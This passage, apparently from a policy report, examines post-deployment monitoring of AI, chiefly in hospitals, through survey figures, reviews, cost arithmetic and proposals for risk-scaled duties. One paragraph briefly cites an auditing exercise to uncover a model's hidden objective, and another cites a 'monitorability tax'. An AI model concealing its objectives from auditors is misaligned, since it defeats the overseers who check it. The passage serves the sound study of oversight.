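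*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that 47.4% of hospitals do not assess accuracy. The review may have counted hospitals without predictive AI as hospitals that don't check it. In 2023, 66% of hospitals used predictive AI, and in the federal figures about 80% of those assessed the accuracy of at least some models. That leaves about 47% of all hospitals that either did not use predictive AI or did not report checking its accuracy (1 − 0.66 × 0.80 ≈ 0.47).

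*From Algorithm to Bedside* goes further and says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but it gives no figure. That claim could be true even if the hospitals answered honestly, as long as few of their checks are systematic.

The survey results on monitoring also cover only predictive models. By 2025, more hospitals used generative AI (77%) than predictive AI (66%), according to a survey of 2,203 hospitals reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

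### Twelve studies without clinician oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil, a doctor who writes about health AI, concludes that human oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

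That conclusion is too strong. His article doesn't name the review, so a reader can't check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies. Researchers may also finish a paper before routine oversight begins, or leave out a monthly meeting because it seems too uninteresting to publish. Evans (2026) points out that where no guidance on method exists, researchers may rely instead on reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should contain. If a guideline doesn't mention oversight after launch, researchers may neither describe it nor set it up.

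Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and described everything that happened, as many as 22% of all deployments could have formal oversight and there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 12 had it (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a review that looked specifically for clinicians' involvement after launch, assessed 1,630 articles in full and found 15 on systems that clinicians can correct or adapt in use, or on related methods. The review shows that such arrangements exist, but its search wasn't designed to measure how common they are. Correcting a system is also different from overseeing it. A doctor who overrides a wrong dose protects one patient, but someone has to count the overrides to notice that the system is getting worse.

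### How the figures can fit together

| Evidence | Sample and period | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz and colleagues | 480 public incidents worldwide, 2020 to 2026 | Do public accounts contain evidence of monitoring? | Not in 77.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1,587 US hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Does the hospital evaluate or monitor its models after launch? | 79% at least some, 58% all or most |
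| The review that Yesil describes | 12 studies of clinical AI, reported in 2026 | Does the study report formal clinician oversight after launch? | None did |

The first two results could both be accurate, although they look contradictory. Suppose 800 of 1,000 systems (80%) have monitoring and every system develops one serious fault. If monitoring catches 95% of faults before the public notices, 40 monitored systems and all 200 unmonitored ones fail in public, so 83% of public failures come from systems without monitoring. If monitoring catches only half of the faults, that share falls to a third.

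An incident database therefore can't show how many systems lack monitoring, and a hospital survey can't show whether the monitoring works. The most likely explanation for the differences is that many organisations check their systems in some way, but far fewer do it regularly and keep a record outsiders can see.

### Why the gaps persist

Participants in the NIST workshops gave reasons why monitoring falls short. Their comments can't establish which reason matters most, but other research supports several of the reasons they gave.

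Many organisations don't know what good monitoring would look like. Rao and colleagues quote one participant as saying, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review, found 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it offered little help with measures or statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, still leaves the question of which measures should trigger action to future research.

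Measures also differ from one use to the next. A company can use the same tool to track outages in all its software. But a benefits agency might measure the share of flagged cases that its investigators clear, which would not help a travel company. Workshop participants said these differences make it hard to build a common monitoring platform.

Organisations often lack a baseline too. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025, and found that only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The finding is about trials rather than monitoring, but a hospital checking whether its device is performing worse than expected will rarely have a published result to compare with.

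Poor visibility across suppliers makes monitoring harder, even for an organisation that knows what to measure. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Deployers usually lack that access too. They may not even know which systems their staff use, because some employees put work questions to chatbots through personal accounts.

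Developers face the reverse problem once other companies adapt their models. One participant said many organisations don't check whether people have adapted a model to produce images of child abuse. Developers also disclose little about how they respond to violations of their usage policies, according to research by Klyman that Rao and colleagues cite. AI agents make monitoring harder because there is no mature standard for identifying which agent did what.

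Suppliers also change their products faster than their customers can adjust. Participants said it was hard to check each new feature against the organisation's policy before it goes live, and to keep documentation up to date. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year. The international standard on AI logging, still a draft in September 2026, could therefore be out of date soon after it is published.

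Competition tempts companies to release AI systems first and measure them later. Participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude even where mistakes have serious consequences, and said that companies don't build monitoring features unless customers want to pay for them. Companies also have a weak incentive to monitor when most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose monitoring would cost the travel company $200,000 a year and prevent $1 million in losses from bad refund advice, of which customers would bear $950,000. Society as a whole would gain $800,000, but the company would lose $150,000.

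A company that finds a fault may have to disclose it, repair it and defend itself in court. Participants complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and said some organisations benefit from keeping socially useful information to themselves.

Cost and staffing are obstacles for organisations that do want to monitor. Comprehensive monitoring uses a lot of computing power, particularly for long tasks by AI agents, and human reviewers must be paid. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", for instance by using slightly weaker models whose reasoning is easier to follow. Hiring is difficult, and an organisation without experts may not realise that it is tracking the wrong things. One participant warned that this leads to "blind spots and overconfidence".

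In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues make a favourable comparison to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. But with four accountable bodies and no clear division of work, each could also assume that another has done the evaluation.

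These causes make each other worse. An organisation with few experts is more likely to buy its AI from a supplier, and then it can't see inside the system. It could demand data in the contract, but without an agreed standard it doesn't know what to ask for. The supplier has little reason to volunteer data that might reveal faults, especially if its competitors don't.

### The burden on small organisations and low-risk uses

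More legal duties could address the weak incentives, but complying with them would take time and money. One workshop participant said compliance had become so burdensome that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. Procedures meant to protect people can therefore delay research that could show whether a system harms them.

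Small organisations have the most reason to complain about the cost of monitoring, because much of it is fixed. If a part-time analyst and the necessary software cost $60,000 a year, monitoring costs about 29 cents a claim for the benefits office with 4,000 claims a week, but about $29 a claim for a small-town office with 40.

The small office would also learn less for its money. The betting test described earlier needs about 250 rechecked claims to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. The large office rechecks 100 claims a week, so it could detect the rise in about two and a half weeks. The small office would need about 25 weeks if it rechecked ten claims a week, which is already a quarter of its claims.

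Expensive duties could therefore lead small organisations to give up useful tools. Independent US hospitals already lag behind, with 37% using predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in a multi-hospital system. Small hospitals were also less likely to check their models for accuracy and bias. Chang and colleagues see signs of a persistent digital divide. But whether patients lose anything when a hospital drops a tool depends on how well the tool works there, which nobody knows without monitoring.

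The objection is more convincing for low-risk uses. If a library's chatbot recommends a dull novel, the reader can return it. If a law required the library to track error rates and hire an auditor, the library would probably end the service.

The usual reply is that duties can scale with risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that administrative uses may need only an audit after the fact, while systems that diagnose or treat patients need checks before their output takes effect and a clear escalation procedure. Article 72 scales duties in roughly this way. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk management it needs, but asks it to document the risks it will not or cannot measure, which even a small office could do on a single page.

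Mumtaz and colleagues propose three tiers. Safety failures and discrimination would call for continuous monitoring and quarterly outside audits, while low-risk uses would get quarterly assessments and a yearly audit. Even the low-risk schedule is a lot for the library. The proposal relies on rates of "non-compliance" that range from 60% to 87% across types of risk. Those rates reflect how often public accounts fail to mention monitoring, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. The severity of possible harm, the number of people affected and whether anyone can reverse the decision would be better criteria.

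Scaling duties by risk gives organisations a reason to describe their systems as low-risk, as the disputes over "high-impact" uses at US federal agencies showed. It also does little for a small organisation with a high-risk use. A missed case of sepsis is just as serious in a hospital with 20 beds as in one with 800, so the small hospital needs as much monitoring at a lower cost.

Sharing the work would lower the cost. Among US hospitals with predictive AI, 80% use models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, so these suppliers could compare results across many hospitals. If 25 small benefits offices each recheck ten claims a week and pool the results, they have 250 in one week, a number that would take one office 25 weeks. Pooling would detect faults in the shared software, but not a badly designed form in one town. Local settings matter too, as the differences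 between hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model showed. Each small organisation would still have to count its own overrides and complaints, and decide who may switch the system off.
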